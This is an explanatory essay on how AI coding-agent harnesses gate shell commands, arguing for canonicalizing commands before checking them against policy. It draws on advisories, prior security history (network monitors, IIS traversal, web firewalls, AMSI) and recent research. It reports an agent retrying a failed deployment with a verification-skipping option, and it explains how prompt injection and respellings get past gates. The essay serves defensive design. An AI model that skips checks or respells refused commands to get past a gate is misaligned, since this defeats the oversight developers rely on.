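# Canonicalizing AI agent commands before checking them against policy

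## Why reading a command's text does not tell you what will run

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read and edit files, run commands, fetch web pages or call other services. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, sends the model a request, carries out the actions specified in the reply, returns the results and repeats the process until the work is done. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI run this loop on a developer's own machine, and one of their tools is the shell, a program (often Bash) that turns a line of text into running programs.

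A shell command that deletes the files in a folder can be about the same length as one that lists them. Harnesses therefore put a gate in front of the shell, a component that decides before anything runs whether to allow a request, refuse it or ask a person. Web requests and calls to remote services (API calls) can pass through a gate too. In each case, the gate must predict the request's effect from its text. Many gates do this by searching the text for patterns. A gate that uses canonicalization instead converts the request into one agreed structure, so that different spellings of the same request come out alike, and then applies its policy to that structure.

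### From the model's reply to the shell

When a developer asks an agent what remains unfinished in a file of notes, the model might reply with a tool call, a short structured message that names the shell tool and contains the string `grep -n TODO notes.txt`. (`grep` prints the lines of a file that contain given text, and `-n` adds line numbers.) Nothing has run at this point. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of the decisions that harnesses make, Joshi (2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision" and treats it as untrusted data until the permission layer has ruled on it.

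Claude Code then puts the request through a series of checks, each of which, as Anthropic explains to developers, can decide the request or pass it to the next check. Hooks, which are small programs the user supplies, run first, followed by three kinds of rules. An allow rule lets a matching request run without asking, an ask rule asks the user to approve it, and a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and according to Anthropic's documentation the first match applies however specific the other rules are. A deny rule for every `aws` command (the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud) therefore also blocks the one listing command that a narrower allow rule names. The harness, not the model, enforces these checks, so instructions in a prompt may change what the model attempts but not what the checks permit.

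The harness escalates any request that matches no rule and is not a command it already treats as read-only. Escalation means sending the request to a person or, in some configurations, to a second model acting as judge, instead of deciding it automatically.

If the answer is yes, the harness hands the command to the shell, and here the trouble starts. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, tested eight coding agents against a real copy of Bash, and all eight pass the shell the original string. Whatever structure the gate worked out on the way to its verdict, Bash starts again from the characters. For a command string s, Li's definition of the gate's decision comes down to

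decision(s) = rules(parse(s)),

where the possible values are allow, ask and deny. What Bash does with the same string is Eff(s, σ): the programs that start and the lasting changes to files, given a state σ of the machine, which covers the working folder, the files outside it and the environment variables that the shell inherits. A false allow is a request for which the decision is "allow" although Eff(s, σ) contains something that the policy prohibits. Bash never consults the output of the gate's parse, and σ appears in only one of the two expressions. Real gates do look at parts of σ (Claude Code, for one, follows symbolic links before it rules on a file), but the scheme shows how little ties the decision to the effect.

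### One command in two spellings

Suppose the developer has an allow rule for exactly `grep -n TODO notes.txt`. On another day the model writes this instead:

`grep -n "TODO" 'notes.txt'`

Quotation marks tell the shell how to treat the characters between them, including where a word begins and ends. Bash removes the marks before it starts the program, so `grep -n TODO notes.txt` and `grep -n "TODO" notes.txt` make the same request. In both cases the operating system receives the same argument list, the program's name followed by its separate arguments: `grep`, `-n`, `TODO`, `notes.txt`.

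A raw-text scan, which searches the request as written without parsing it, finds a difference at the ninth character, so the allow rule does not apply and the gate interrupts the developer unnecessarily. A gate that works on a canonical form, the one agreed structure to which different spellings reduce, would turn the request and the rule into argument lists and find that all four items match. An argument list is enough for this command, but not for a line that contains several program calls, each of which is a simple command with its own words, variable assignments and redirections (instructions to read from or write to a file).

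The same difference in spelling that causes a needless prompt under an allow rule can cause a false allow under a deny rule. If the deny rule describes a prohibited command in one spelling and the request uses another, the scan finds no match. The command then runs if a broad allow rule or a permissive default covers it.

Claude Code sits somewhere between the two designs. The harness first splits a compound line at its separators and removes certain wrappers, which are programs used to run other programs, for example with a time limit. It then matches the remaining text against its shell rules. A deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces, and Anthropic tells users in its documentation not to treat the rule as a security boundary around the program.

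A parser helps only as far as it agrees with Bash. Where they disagree, the result is a parser mismatch, in which the gate and the program that acts on the request interpret the same text differently. The gate may find one command where the shell finds two, or treat something as an argument when the shell treats it as an instruction. This is arguably worse than using a crude scan, because everyone knows a scan is crude, while a parser's output looks reliable.

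Even if a checker and the shell agree perfectly on a command's grammar, the text doesn't show the result of expansion, in which the shell replaces variables, wildcards and nested commands with their values before a program starts. In `grep -n TODO *.txt`, the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of the text files in the folder, so the same line can produce different arguments in different folders. Those file names may come from a repository that a stranger wrote, and one could turn out to be an option that changes what the program does. For that reason, Claude Code asks before it runs some otherwise read-only programs with an unquoted wildcard.

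### Who chooses the wording

Agents read source files, build logs, bug reports and web pages as they work, and any of these may contain text planted to steer the model, a technique known as prompt injection. An attacker can thereby determine what command the model issues, possibly down to its spelling. In Li's threat model, the adversary controls the untrusted text that the agent reads and also the files, links, scripts and version-control metadata inside the working folder. Programs and settings outside that folder are assumed to be trustworthy. A gate could rely on the model's usual spellings if a well-meaning model with steady habits were the only author of commands, but against this adversary it must also judge the spellings that are hardest to interpret.

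Attackers are not the only source of dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, planted instructions have hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said at the time that it did not see the last of these in practice, but it did see overeager agents. In one incident from its internal log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. The agent treated the check as an obstacle, with no attacker involved, and it could respond the same way to a gate that refuses one wording of a command. Joshi records as an open question whether models retry a refused action in another spelling, and notes that the text of a refusal can discourage this but cannot prevent it.

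Auto mode, the subject of Anthropic's piece, hands approvals to a language-model classifier instructed to judge an action's real-world impact rather than the surface text of the call. Canonicalization pursues the same aim with fixed rules. A third kind of protection, the sandbox, does not examine the text at all. It uses the operating system to limit what a running process can read, write or contact, and according to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, these limits hold regardless of what the command does. But a sandbox cannot replace the gate because its rules, as Joshi observes, match paths and operations rather than intent. Deleting a file in the working folder is the same operation whether or not the developer wanted the file gone.

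A gate should not simply ask whenever a line looks odd, because agents doing legitimate work write odd lines all day. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer who built templates of more than 80 allow patterns and spent a week adjusting colons, spaces and wildcards. Claude Code still stopped at compound lines, such as one that changed to a project folder, fetched updates, and showed the first few incoming changes. The same account later cautions that a prompt on such a line does not show that the gate failed to parse it, since changing folders can need its own permission. Either way, the needless prompts led a careful user to replace the narrow rules with a single broad one that checks almost nothing.

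Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash by hand. Many such rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly anything. Users approve 97% of the prompts they get, but most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Better evidence comes from the company's experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its automated judge when it published these numbers, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment,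 but these caveats explain the decline over a session less easily than the low overall rate. False alarms from a raw-text scan seem to make users less attentive to later, real ones.

### How often gates have failed

Li counted 171 distinct public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 that describe a way past an agent's shell approval gate. Ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, account for 58. The other 113, about two thirds of the total, concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent with the same kind of gate. Its gate may have been unusually weak, or unusually many people may have been examining it. The count does not show which explanation is right or how often a gate fails in ordinary use, but it does show that the problem is not limited to one vendor. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*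 (2026) reports that GuardFall, a survey by the security firm Adversa AI, found ten of eleven popular open-source agents exposed to mismatches between filter and shell.

In *Coding-Agenten*, Cornelißen (2026) sees one pattern in five advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026: the agent checks something other than what finally runs. How this happens differs a good deal from case to case.

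| Product | General kind of fault | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The gate's parser did not account for something Bash does during expansion | Fixed in version 2.25.4, a month before the advisory |
| Roo Code | The gate removed redirections from the text before matching it, and removed too much | None to come: the project has been in archive since May 2026 |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | An untrusted project's own tool-server settings could cause code to run | Fixed in version 26.8.3 |
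| Z.ai ZCode | The agent connected to tool servers named in a repository without asking | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | The library passed on a session identifier unchecked, and the receiving program could read it as an option | Fixed in version 0.2.121, in July 2026 |

Only the first two are mismatches between a gate and a shell. Li's inventory covers both products and that month, so they are probably among the 171 already. Roo Code's gate simplified the command before checking it, which is the right first step toward canonicalization, but it did so by deleting pieces of text, and the line it checked was no longer equivalent to the line that Bash received. Junie CLI and ZCode had no approval step to bypass, so better parsing would not have helped. The remedy for them is to ask before starting a tool server (a program that supplies an agent with further tools) that came with somebody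 else's project. In the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, no shell misread anything, but the fault is related to the shell cases because one program passed a value that the next treated as an instruction. It put at risk only applications that accepted session identifiers from outside.

### What a gate's builder has to settle

Anyone building a gate on canonical forms must first decide what to parse. "A shell command" is not specific enough, because shells differ, and an interpretation that is exact for one may be wrong for another. Joshi would let a command run without approval only if the gate interprets every character exactly as every supported shell would, and says the harness from which the catalogue grew does not meet this standard. Web addresses and API calls have their own grammars, and a shell command can contain a program in another language inside one of its arguments.

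Designers must also decide how far the gate should resolve what the parser finds. Removing quotation marks is safe and easy. Finding the program that a wrapper starts requires knowledge of that wrapper. Replacing a variable with its value, or a file name with the file it leads to, lets the gate check something closer to the command's actual effect, but the result then depends on state that may change right after the check.

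The parser will fail on some commands, and the gate needs a policy for them. A gate that fails closed escalates or refuses any command it cannot interpret. Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks when a command exceeds 10,000 characters. These requests add to the prompts that wear down a human reviewer's attention. If nobody is present, as in a scheduled overnight job, a request could wait forever, so Joshi's rule is to refuse at once and tell the model that no one is there.

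Finally, the builder must ensure that the approved request is the one that runs. A gate can parse a command well, resolve it carefully and refuse everything doubtful, but if it then passes the original string to Bash, Bash will interpret the string again and may interpret it differently. The builder must either show that Bash's interpretation will match the gate's or run the approved structure directly, without reinterpreting it.

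## What network monitors, web firewalls and antivirus learned first

Security engineers dealt with parser mismatches for decades before agents began writing shell commands. Network monitors, web firewalls and antivirus programs all check data that another program will interpret, and their designers have already tried most of the fixes available to someone building a command gate.

### Monitors that reconstruct the wrong text

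A network intrusion detection system copies the traffic on a network and searches it for signs of attack. Computers send data in packets, small pieces that can arrive late, twice or out of order, so the monitor has to reassemble them the same way the receiving computer does. After reassembly, most products of the 1990s looked for a fixed string such as `phf`, the name of a web program with a known flaw.

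Such a monitor has to predict how another machine will behave, and Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that the packets don't contain enough information to do this. Most operating systems discard a packet that fails an integrity check, but a carelessly written one may accept it. A computer that has run out of memory discards valid packets. If the monitor keeps a packet that the computer dropped, or drops one that the computer kept, the two end up with different texts. Ptacek and Newsham thought it was probably impossible to reconstruct accurately what happens on a machine by watching its shell sessions from the network. A gate attempts something similar, but must do it before the session takes place.

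Ptacek and Newsham sent a `phf` request past four popular network monitors in many different forms. All four detected it when it was sent normally, but none detected it in any test that split the packets into fragments, which every receiving computer has to be able to reassemble. One of the four, Network Flight Recorder, could also reassemble fragments, but its string search did not work on traffic that arrived that way. Ptacek and Newsham warned that the number of failed tests is a poor guide to which product was best, because a single bug could make a product fail a whole group of tests.

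A monitor that only watches traffic also fails open, meaning that traffic continues if the monitor crashes. Ptacek and Newsham contrasted this with a good firewall, which cuts the network off when it crashes. An agent's gate can work like the firewall, because the harness can hold every command until the gate returns a verdict, as long as the harness isn't programmed to treat a crash as approval. Some monitors could also respond to an attack by blocking the sender's address, but an attacker could forge the address of a server that the site depended on and cause the monitor to block that server.

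### Rewriting traffic until one reading remains

Three years later, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, separated the faults that better programming can fix from those it can't. If a monitor doesn't support part of a protocol, its programmers can add that support. But programming alone can't reveal how a particular computer treats an unusual packet, or whether the packet will reach that computer. Similarly, a gate's programmers can add missing Bash syntax to the parser, but they can't add the results of expansion.

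One solution is to follow every possible reading at once. This works for a login over Telnet, an old protocol for remote terminals, when it is unclear whether Backspace or Delete erases the last character. The monitor keeps only two versions of the text, however much the user types. It does not work when each ambiguous packet adds a new choice, because k independent choices between two readings produce 2^k texts. In an example from the paper, eight packets leave four letters in doubt, which allows sixteen different words. Handley and colleagues also considered building a database of how every machine at the site behaves, which could be an immense task. Another option they considered was to run the monitor on the machines themselves, which would remove the ambiguity but require software on all of them.

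They settled on a normalizer, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites ambiguous packets before passing them on. For example, if two copies of the same stretch of text differ, the normalizer can overwrite the later copy with the earlier one. The monitor and the receiving computer then get the same text, whichever copy the computer would have kept.

To find the ambiguities, the researchers went through the packet formats field by field, asking what values each field could hold, how an attacker might use them and what a correction would break. They listed 73 corrections and built 54 of them into a program called norm. Many of the corrections address cases that looked very unlikely, but the researchers made them because they might have missed an attack that depended on such a case.

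The normalizer needs memory to hold fragments until it has a complete packet, and to keep text that the receiver has not yet acknowledged in case a different version follows. An attacker can try to fill that memory. The normalizer can respond by discarding old fragments and stalled connections, and it can fail closed, but *Network Intrusion Detection* warns that an attacker might use this behavior to cut off legitimate users. A normalizer that restarts in the middle of a connection also loses certain settings that the two computers agree on only when they connect, and it can't recover them from the traffic. For one such setting, the paper identifies only two safe options, which are to store it permanently or to forbid its use. Forbidding it would slow down fast long-distance connections.

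Speed was the smaller problem. On a PC that cost under $1,000, norm copied a sample of 100,000 real packets from one area of memory to another at about 727,000 packets a second. With every check switched on, the rate fell to 101,000. These figures leave out receiving and sending packets, but the researchers judged that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions. Badly fragmented traffic in scrambled order reduced the rate from 397 megabits a second to 41.

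The normalizer also changes traffic that has nothing wrong with it, a problem that faster hardware does not reduce. Norm made 112,308 corrections to those 100,000 packets, mostly simple ones such as raising the counter that limits how many steps a packet may take across the network. This ensures that the packet reaches its destination, but it breaks `traceroute`, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets with low counters. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site, and feared that people would give up useful behavior for short-term convenience.

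Even then, one ambiguity remained. TCP lets a sender mark a character as urgent, and a setting in the receiving application determines whether that character appears in the text. The normalizer has no access to that setting, so it can't determine whether to keep the character.

### Web servers that checked at the wrong moment

A web address can contain encoded characters, such as `%20` for a space, and relative references to the parent folder. A web server that should serve files only from certain folders therefore needs to decode the address and work out where the path leads before deciding whether to serve the file.

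MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that validate input before canonicalizing it. In its example, a program checks that a path starts with the name of an approved folder before resolving the path. But a path can start with that name and still lead outside the folder. The corrected program resolves the path first and applies the same check to the result.

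Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), had a fault of this kind in 2000. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000) explains that IIS normally refused relative references that led out of the web folders, but accepted them in certain Unicode encodings. The server decoded these only after checking the path, so a visitor could run operating system commands on it. The patch from Microsoft (2000) made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid rather than guess its meaning. Microsoft had released the same patch two months earlier for a different canonicalization fault, so customers who had installed it were already safe.

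The following May, IIS needed another repair. CERT Coordination Center's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) describes how IIS this time decoded the address, checked it, and then decoded it again. If D stands for one round of decoding and x for the address, IIS checked D(x) and acted on D(D(x)). For most addresses the two are identical because the first round leaves nothing to decode, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the fault. They differ when the first round's output looks like encoded text. Microsoft (2001) moved the security checks after all the translation steps.

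To avoid both mistakes, MITRE advises decoding and canonicalizing input before validating it, and not decoding the same input twice. For a gate, the second rule means decoding exactly as many times as the receiving program does. A gate that decodes too few times misses anything the program decodes later. Extra decoding makes the gate check a request that won't be carried out, so it may refuse a harmless file whose real name contains a percent sign and two digits, or turn a dangerous request into one that looks safe.

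Both organizations also recommended measures that did not depend on reading the address correctly. Administrators could limit which files the server's account could access, and they could keep the web folders on a separate drive, since relative references could not lead to another drive. The CERT Coordination Center cautioned that the separate drive gave only very limited protection. File permissions were the stronger measure, and they correspond to the sandbox around an agent.

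### Firewalls that match against a transformed copy

A web application firewall inspects requests to a web application and blocks those that match its rules. In ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, a rule can specify a chain of transformations to apply before matching. One chain might decode URL encoding, change capitals to lower case and compress runs of spaces. Version 2 has 19 transformation functions, according to a post by its designer on the site of the security company LevelBlue. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity Advanced Topic of the Week* later announced a user-contributed function for command lines.

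In the post, the designer cautions that the right transformation depends on where the data will end up, and that the wrong one may help an attacker. If a rule deletes text that the application would have acted on, the rule checks a different request from the one the application receives. Roo Code's gate had much the same flaw. The designer let users configure the chain of transformations for each situation, but acknowledged that this made the tool harder to use.

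ModSecurity applies these functions to a copy of the request in memory, and its *Transformation functions* states that the original never changes. Leaving the original intact avoids the damage a normalizer can do to legitimate traffic. It also loses the normalizer's main benefit, because the application still interprets the original by its own rules, as Bash does with the string a harness passes to it.

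Chains of text transformations work poorly for recognizing another language inside a request. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data, such as a name, hoping the application will pass them to its database. Firewalls mostly looked for these commands with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe strings. According to Dark Reading's *Simplifying SQL Injection Detection*, Nick Galbreath, then a director of engineering at Etsy, argued that SQL is too rich a language for this approach.

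Galbreath's alternative, a library called libinjection, first splits the input into SQL tokens such as keywords, numbers and operators. The libinjection code then folds the sequence to at most five tokens and compares the resulting fingerprint, a short code for the token types, with a list. Changes in names, numbers or spacing generally don't change the fingerprint. The input may land inside or outside a quoted string, so the library tries each context. This is the parallel reading that Handley and colleagues considered, and it is practical here because there are only a few possibilities.

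According to InfoconDB's *libinjection* (2012), a record of the talk that introduced the library, libinjection was trained on tens of thousands of real attacks and hundreds of millions of inputs from a popular website. Its verdict is therefore a statistical judgment about a canonical form, and an attack unlike the samples could still get through. The order of steps also still matters when input is tokenized. According to a comment in libinjection's example program, a real application would decode the URL encoding first.

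More than a decade later, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, found that widely used firewalls and the web frameworks behind them still often parsed the same request body differently. Their proposed fix, HTTP-Normalizer, goes back to changing what the application receives. It handles multipart bodies, the format that browsers use to upload files. A strict parser, generated from the grammar in the official internet standards, reads the body into a data structure that holds only the necessary parts, leaving out obsolete and optional features. The normalizer then writes a new body from the structure and forwards that. It rejects the request if the body is malformed or depends on an obsolete feature.

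Akhavani and colleagues tested the normalizer on 63 requests that had exposed mismatches. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. It also accepted every valid body taken from the test suites of three software projects. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because real clients send many bodies that no test suite contains. The researchers acknowledge that firewall vendors must balance strictness against compatibility. They describe the tool as a proof of concept and did not optimize it for speed.

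### Antivirus and the program that unpacks itself

Files are harder for antivirus programs to canonicalize, because a scanned file may reconstruct its real content only when it runs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores the original in memory. Legitimate publishers use packers to save space or protect their code. Malware authors use them because the file on disk then contains none of the byte sequences a scanner looks for.

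Scanners can include a separate unpacker for each known packer, but each new packer then needs another one. Emulation is more general. The scanner runs the file on a simulated processor with an imitation operating system, waits for the program to unpack itself and searches the simulated memory. Because the program does the canonicalization, the scanner doesn't need an unpacker written for that packer.

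Emulation is slow, though. The user is waiting to open the file, so the emulator has to stop after a limited time, even if the program hasn't finished unpacking. The imitation operating system is never complete, and a program may behave differently there than on a real machine. An emulator is also a large piece of software that processes hostile input, often with high privileges, so a bug in it can endanger the computer it protects.

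Scripts pose the same problem. A script in PowerShell, the Windows command language, can assemble a second script from encoded pieces and run it without writing it to disk. Microsoft introduced the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) with Windows 10 in 2015 to deal with this. Before PowerShell runs a block of text, including one that an earlier block has just decoded, it passes the text to the installed antivirus product. If the product identifies the block as malicious, PowerShell doesn't run it. The scanner no longer has to imitate PowerShell to undo the encoding, however many layers there are, because PowerShell has to decode the script before running it and gives the scanner the result.

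This removes much of the disagreement about decoding, but the scanner still has to recognize harmful code, and it gets nothing from engines whose makers have not added the call. The check also comes late, because the first script is already running when the engine submits the second.

### A strict grammar for a shell line

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, traces most of these failures to programs that start acting on input before establishing that all of it is valid. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus, who is also one of the WAFFLED researchers, developed the approach from around 2010. Patterson had already worked on the problem with Robert Hansen. Their *Stopping Injection Attacks with Computational Theory* promised input validation that would not force a choice between convenience and security, and InfoconDB credits their 2005 talk with proving that regular expressions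 can never fully solve injection. A regular expression, in the strict mathematical sense, can't keep track of unlimited nesting, which SQL allows.

Under LangSec, a designer writes down a grammar for the inputs that a program should accept. The program first checks whether the whole input matches the grammar. If it does, the program works only with the parsed result, and otherwise it rejects the input. The grammar should also be as simple as the job allows, partly because complicated grammars are hard to compare. No algorithm can always determine whether two context-free grammars, a class that includes the nested syntax of most programming languages, describe the same language. Two complicated parsers may therefore agree on every test anyone tries and still differ on some other input.

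The builder of a gate can't simplify Bash's complicated grammar, but can define a small part of it that the gate accepts and escalate everything else. Such strictness is more practical with agents than it was on the web, because a model can often rewrite a rejected command in a plainer form, whereas an old browser can't rephrase a request that a firewall rejects. Speed also matters less, since an agent sends a gate far fewer than 100,000 commands a second. A gate can adopt the rule against early validation unchanged and, like a normalizer, deliver the form it checked.

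The older methods are limited for shell commands because a shell line is a program. A packet has a fixed set of fields, and a normalizer can often determine how the receiver will interpret them. A grammar can show how Bash divides a line into commands and words, but not what the programs named in that line will do. `python build.py` has the same canonical form whatever `build.py` contains, and no algorithm can determine in general what a program will do from its text. Emulating the command would require a convincing copy of the developer's files, settings and remote services, and the verdict would hold only as long as the originals stayed the same.

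An equivalent of AMSI for the shell would check each argument list after expansion, just before the program starts, when actual file names have replaced any wildcards. But if it refused the third command in a line, the first two would already have run, and the developer could have to undo a half-finished change.

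## Choosing what the policy is checked against

A gate can compare its policy rules with a command's raw text, its argument list after expansion, or the files the gate has worked out the command will touch. Each step away from the raw text reduces more spellings of a command to the same form and lets a rule describe the request more directly. But each step also requires more information, some of which may be wrong or out of date.

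### Three spellings of one file read

Suppose a developer lets an agent read the notes in `/home/ana/project`, the current working folder. The program `cat` prints a file, and the model might call it in any of these ways:

- `cat notes.txt`
- `cat "notes.txt"`
- `/usr/bin/cat /home/ana/project/notes.txt`

On an ordinary Linux machine, all three run the same program on the same file. The gate may treat them as one request or as several, depending on what it compares.

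| Level | Different requests found | What a rule can describe | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 3 | Exact strings, prefixes and patterns | The request alone |
| Normalized text | 3, or 2 if the gate deletes quotation marks | The same, with fewer variants | Rewriting rules that agree with the shell |
| Simple commands | 3 | Each program call and redirection separately | The shell's grammar |
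| Argument lists | 2 | A program and its arguments, in order | Quote removal and the results of expansion |
| Actions with resolved targets | 1 | An operation and the file or area it affects | The working folder, the file system and knowledge of each program |
| Requests typed from the start | 1, after the gate resolves the path | The fields that a tool defines | A tool that does what its definition promises |

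A raw-text rule for one exact string is safer than it looks. The gate can't misparse the command, because Bash parses the same string the same way under the same settings. However, the files involved may have changed since the developer approved the command.

Wildcards can make a rule cover more than intended. `sudo`, a Unix program that lets chosen users run chosen commands with another user's rights, joins a command's arguments into one string before matching them. According to the `sudo` manual that Arch Linux publishes, a wildcard can therefore match across arguments, so a rule intended for one log file may also cover a second. The manual recommends a pattern that excludes white space. A rule matched against an argument list wouldn't need this fix, because the list keeps the arguments separate.

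Normalizing the text removes some variation between equivalent commands, but it can easily erase differences that matter. Deleting quotation marks makes `cat notes.txt` and `cat "notes.txt"` identical, but it also makes `cat "my notes.txt"`, which reads one file, identical to `cat my notes.txt`, which reads two. As with ModSecurity's transformations, a rewrite has to suit the program that will interpret the text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rules for PowerShell ignore case and treat common aliases as the full command name. PowerShell does the same. On Linux, however, `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` can be different files, so ignoring case could conflate them.

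Dividing a line into simple commands doesn't help with these spellings, because each line holds only one command and the words keep their quotation marks. On longer lines, it lets a rule apply to each program call and each redirection separately. Claude Code checks the target of a redirection against its file rules, as if the model had used the harness's tools to read or write that file.

Once the gate removes the quotation marks and resolves any expansion, `cat notes.txt` and `cat "notes.txt"` produce the same argument list. Codex CLI checks its rules against this list. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a guide for Codex users, each rule lists the items that must come first in the argument list and may give alternatives for any of them. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. Codex splits a shell line into argument lists only if the line consists of plain words joined by a few operators.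 If the line contains a variable, wildcard or redirection, Codex treats the whole line as a single argument to Bash, and an allow rule for one of the programs in the line doesn't apply.

Argument lists still depend on how the model names and orders things. An option in an unexpected position changes the list, so an allow rule may miss a call its author meant to allow. Using a program's full path can cause the same problem. Codex's rule engine, *execpolicy*, originally compared the literal first item, so a rule for `git` did not match `/usr/bin/git`. A later change added a way to list the absolute paths that count as a given program.

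To recognize all three spellings as one request, the gate has to resolve the names in them. It finds `cat` through the search path, the list of folders where the shell looks for programs. It joins `notes.txt` to the working folder and follows any symbolic links. The gate also needs a way to tell which arguments are files to read, because the argument list doesn't show this. `cat` treats its argument as a file, but in `grep TODO notes.txt`, `TODO` is a search pattern and only `notes.txt` is a file. A utility specification supplies this information by listing the options and operands that a program may receive under the policy, and the gate escalates everything else. A rule can then allow reading anything in the project folder, whichever specified program does the reading.

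An agent can also use typed tools instead of the shell. If the harness offers a file-reading tool with one field for the path, the tool's definition fixes what that field means, so the gate has no quotation marks to remove, though it still has to resolve the path. Typed tools cover only the operations that someone has built them for, and rules on them protect little if the agent also has a shell. Claude Code applies its file rules to its own file tools and to the file commands it recognizes in Bash, but not to a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for that case.

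### Different programs with the same effect

Removing quotation marks and resolving paths gives different spellings of one call the same form, but it leaves calls to different programs distinct even when they do the same thing. For example, `head` prints the first ten lines of a file by default, so if `notes.txt` has eight lines, `head notes.txt` prints the same output as `cat notes.txt`. A parser has no basis for converting one into the other, and doing so would be wrong because the outputs differ once the file has more than ten lines.

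A gate can still put both commands under one rule if someone has specified `cat` and `head` as programs that read the files they name. *AIRGuard* (2026) describes a similar approach for tool calls, in which a guard maps each call to a target, an expected effect and a capability from a fixed vocabulary. Tools with different names fall under the same policy if they have the same capability. The guard also records the resource whose content most directly led the agent to propose the call.

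Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, extend this to agents that can reach the same data through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or a tool server. The same policy then applies whether an agent grants someone read access to a repository through a dialog box or by command. Their reference system covers 12 kinds of effect and 60 routes to them, and each route has its own normalizer, which converts a request into a common description of the effect. Zhu and Wang state that the system does not infer equivalence for arbitrary programs, so somebody has to list the routes and write the normalizers, and the guarantees cover only the listed routes.

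### Consequences for allow rules and deny rules

The gate computes a canonical form k(x) from each request x. If x and y are the same call but k(x) ≠ k(y), allow rules cause needless prompts and deny rules may let through calls they should block, as with the two `grep` spellings. If x and y are different calls but k(x) = k(y), an allow rule for a harmless x also allows a harmful y, and a deny rule for a harmful x also blocks a harmless y.

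Allow rules need a canonical form that keeps every detail that could matter, while deny rules need one that drops every detail that doesn't. Broad promises of equivalence are therefore risky. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a company's account of its own authorization layer, promises that equivalent actions will have identical representations. In its example, two emails get the same representation although the text of one ends in an extra space. The space is harmless in an email, but a Linux file name can end in a space, so the same trimming would give two different files the same representation.

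A gate can check allow and deny rules against different forms of the same request, as Claude Code does in at least two places. Shell commands can begin by setting variables for the program they run. Claude Code ignores all such assignments when matching deny rules, but when matching allow rules it ignores only those that set certain variables known to be safe. When a path given to Claude's file tools goes through a symbolic link, a deny rule applies if either the requested path or the file it leads to matches, while an allow rule applies only if both match.

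Even perfect canonicalization doesn't stop a different program from doing what a deny rule was meant to block. A program missing from an allow list triggers a request for approval, while one missing from a deny list may run. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) studied 1,709 real denylists and found that, across seven kinds of file operation, 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists aimed at an operation failed to block it completely. The `sudo` manual similarly warns administrators that permitting everything and then subtracting a few commands is "generally not effective" and that the resulting restrictions are advisory at best.

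It is safer to rely on allow rules and escalate everything else. Deny rules still help catch a well-meaning agent's habitual mistakes, and a deny rule that protects a resolved file covers more cases than one that names a program.

However, an allow rule that names only a program can be too broad, because arguments can make a program normally used for inspection write a file or start another program. Li tested eight checkers, and each allowed such commands in 9 to 47 of 55 cases. Splitting the line more accurately would not have helped, because the harmful effect came from arguments that the gate could already read.

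### A gate that judges verbs and zones

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests how well a gate works on Windows when it judges structured actions instead of text. Agents could submit command strings or structured intents, which are records with an operation from a fixed list, absolute paths and typed arguments. A gate that accepted only command strings allowed 43.6% of 117 attempts to get past it. One that accepted only structured intents allowed 22.2%, but only 18 attempts could take that form, so the figures are not directly comparable. The full design, which accepted both, allowed 30.8%. Adding a sandbox cut this to 7.7%, so much of the final protection came from the operating system.

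In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) then moved the gate to Linux and tested it more closely. A component called the realiser first turns the command into an action. For `cat notes.txt`, the action would contain the verb `cat`, the operand `notes.txt`, the path it resolves to and the zone containing that path. The realiser also records any variables the command sets for the program and how many targets expansion added. If the command gives the program by path, the realiser adds a cryptographic fingerprint of the program file.

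A zone is a part of the file system with its own level of protection, and the test machine had five. In the first, the working area, the gate was the only defense. The agent's account had permission to write to the second, but the policy protected it, so Jing could distinguish the gate's effect from that of ordinary file permissions. The third was reserved for the administrator, the fourth was writable but outside the project, and the fifth, classed as foreign, covered everything else.

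Seven rules produce a verdict of allow, ask or deny. The gate fails closed if the realiser can't interpret the command or the gate itself hits an error. It checks whether the verb is sensitive, which program will run and which zone each resolved target lies in. A separate rule protects the top folder of the working area, and another checks for commands that act on several objects or whose wildcards have added targets. If the agent has declared its intended targets, the last rule checks that they include everything the command would affect.

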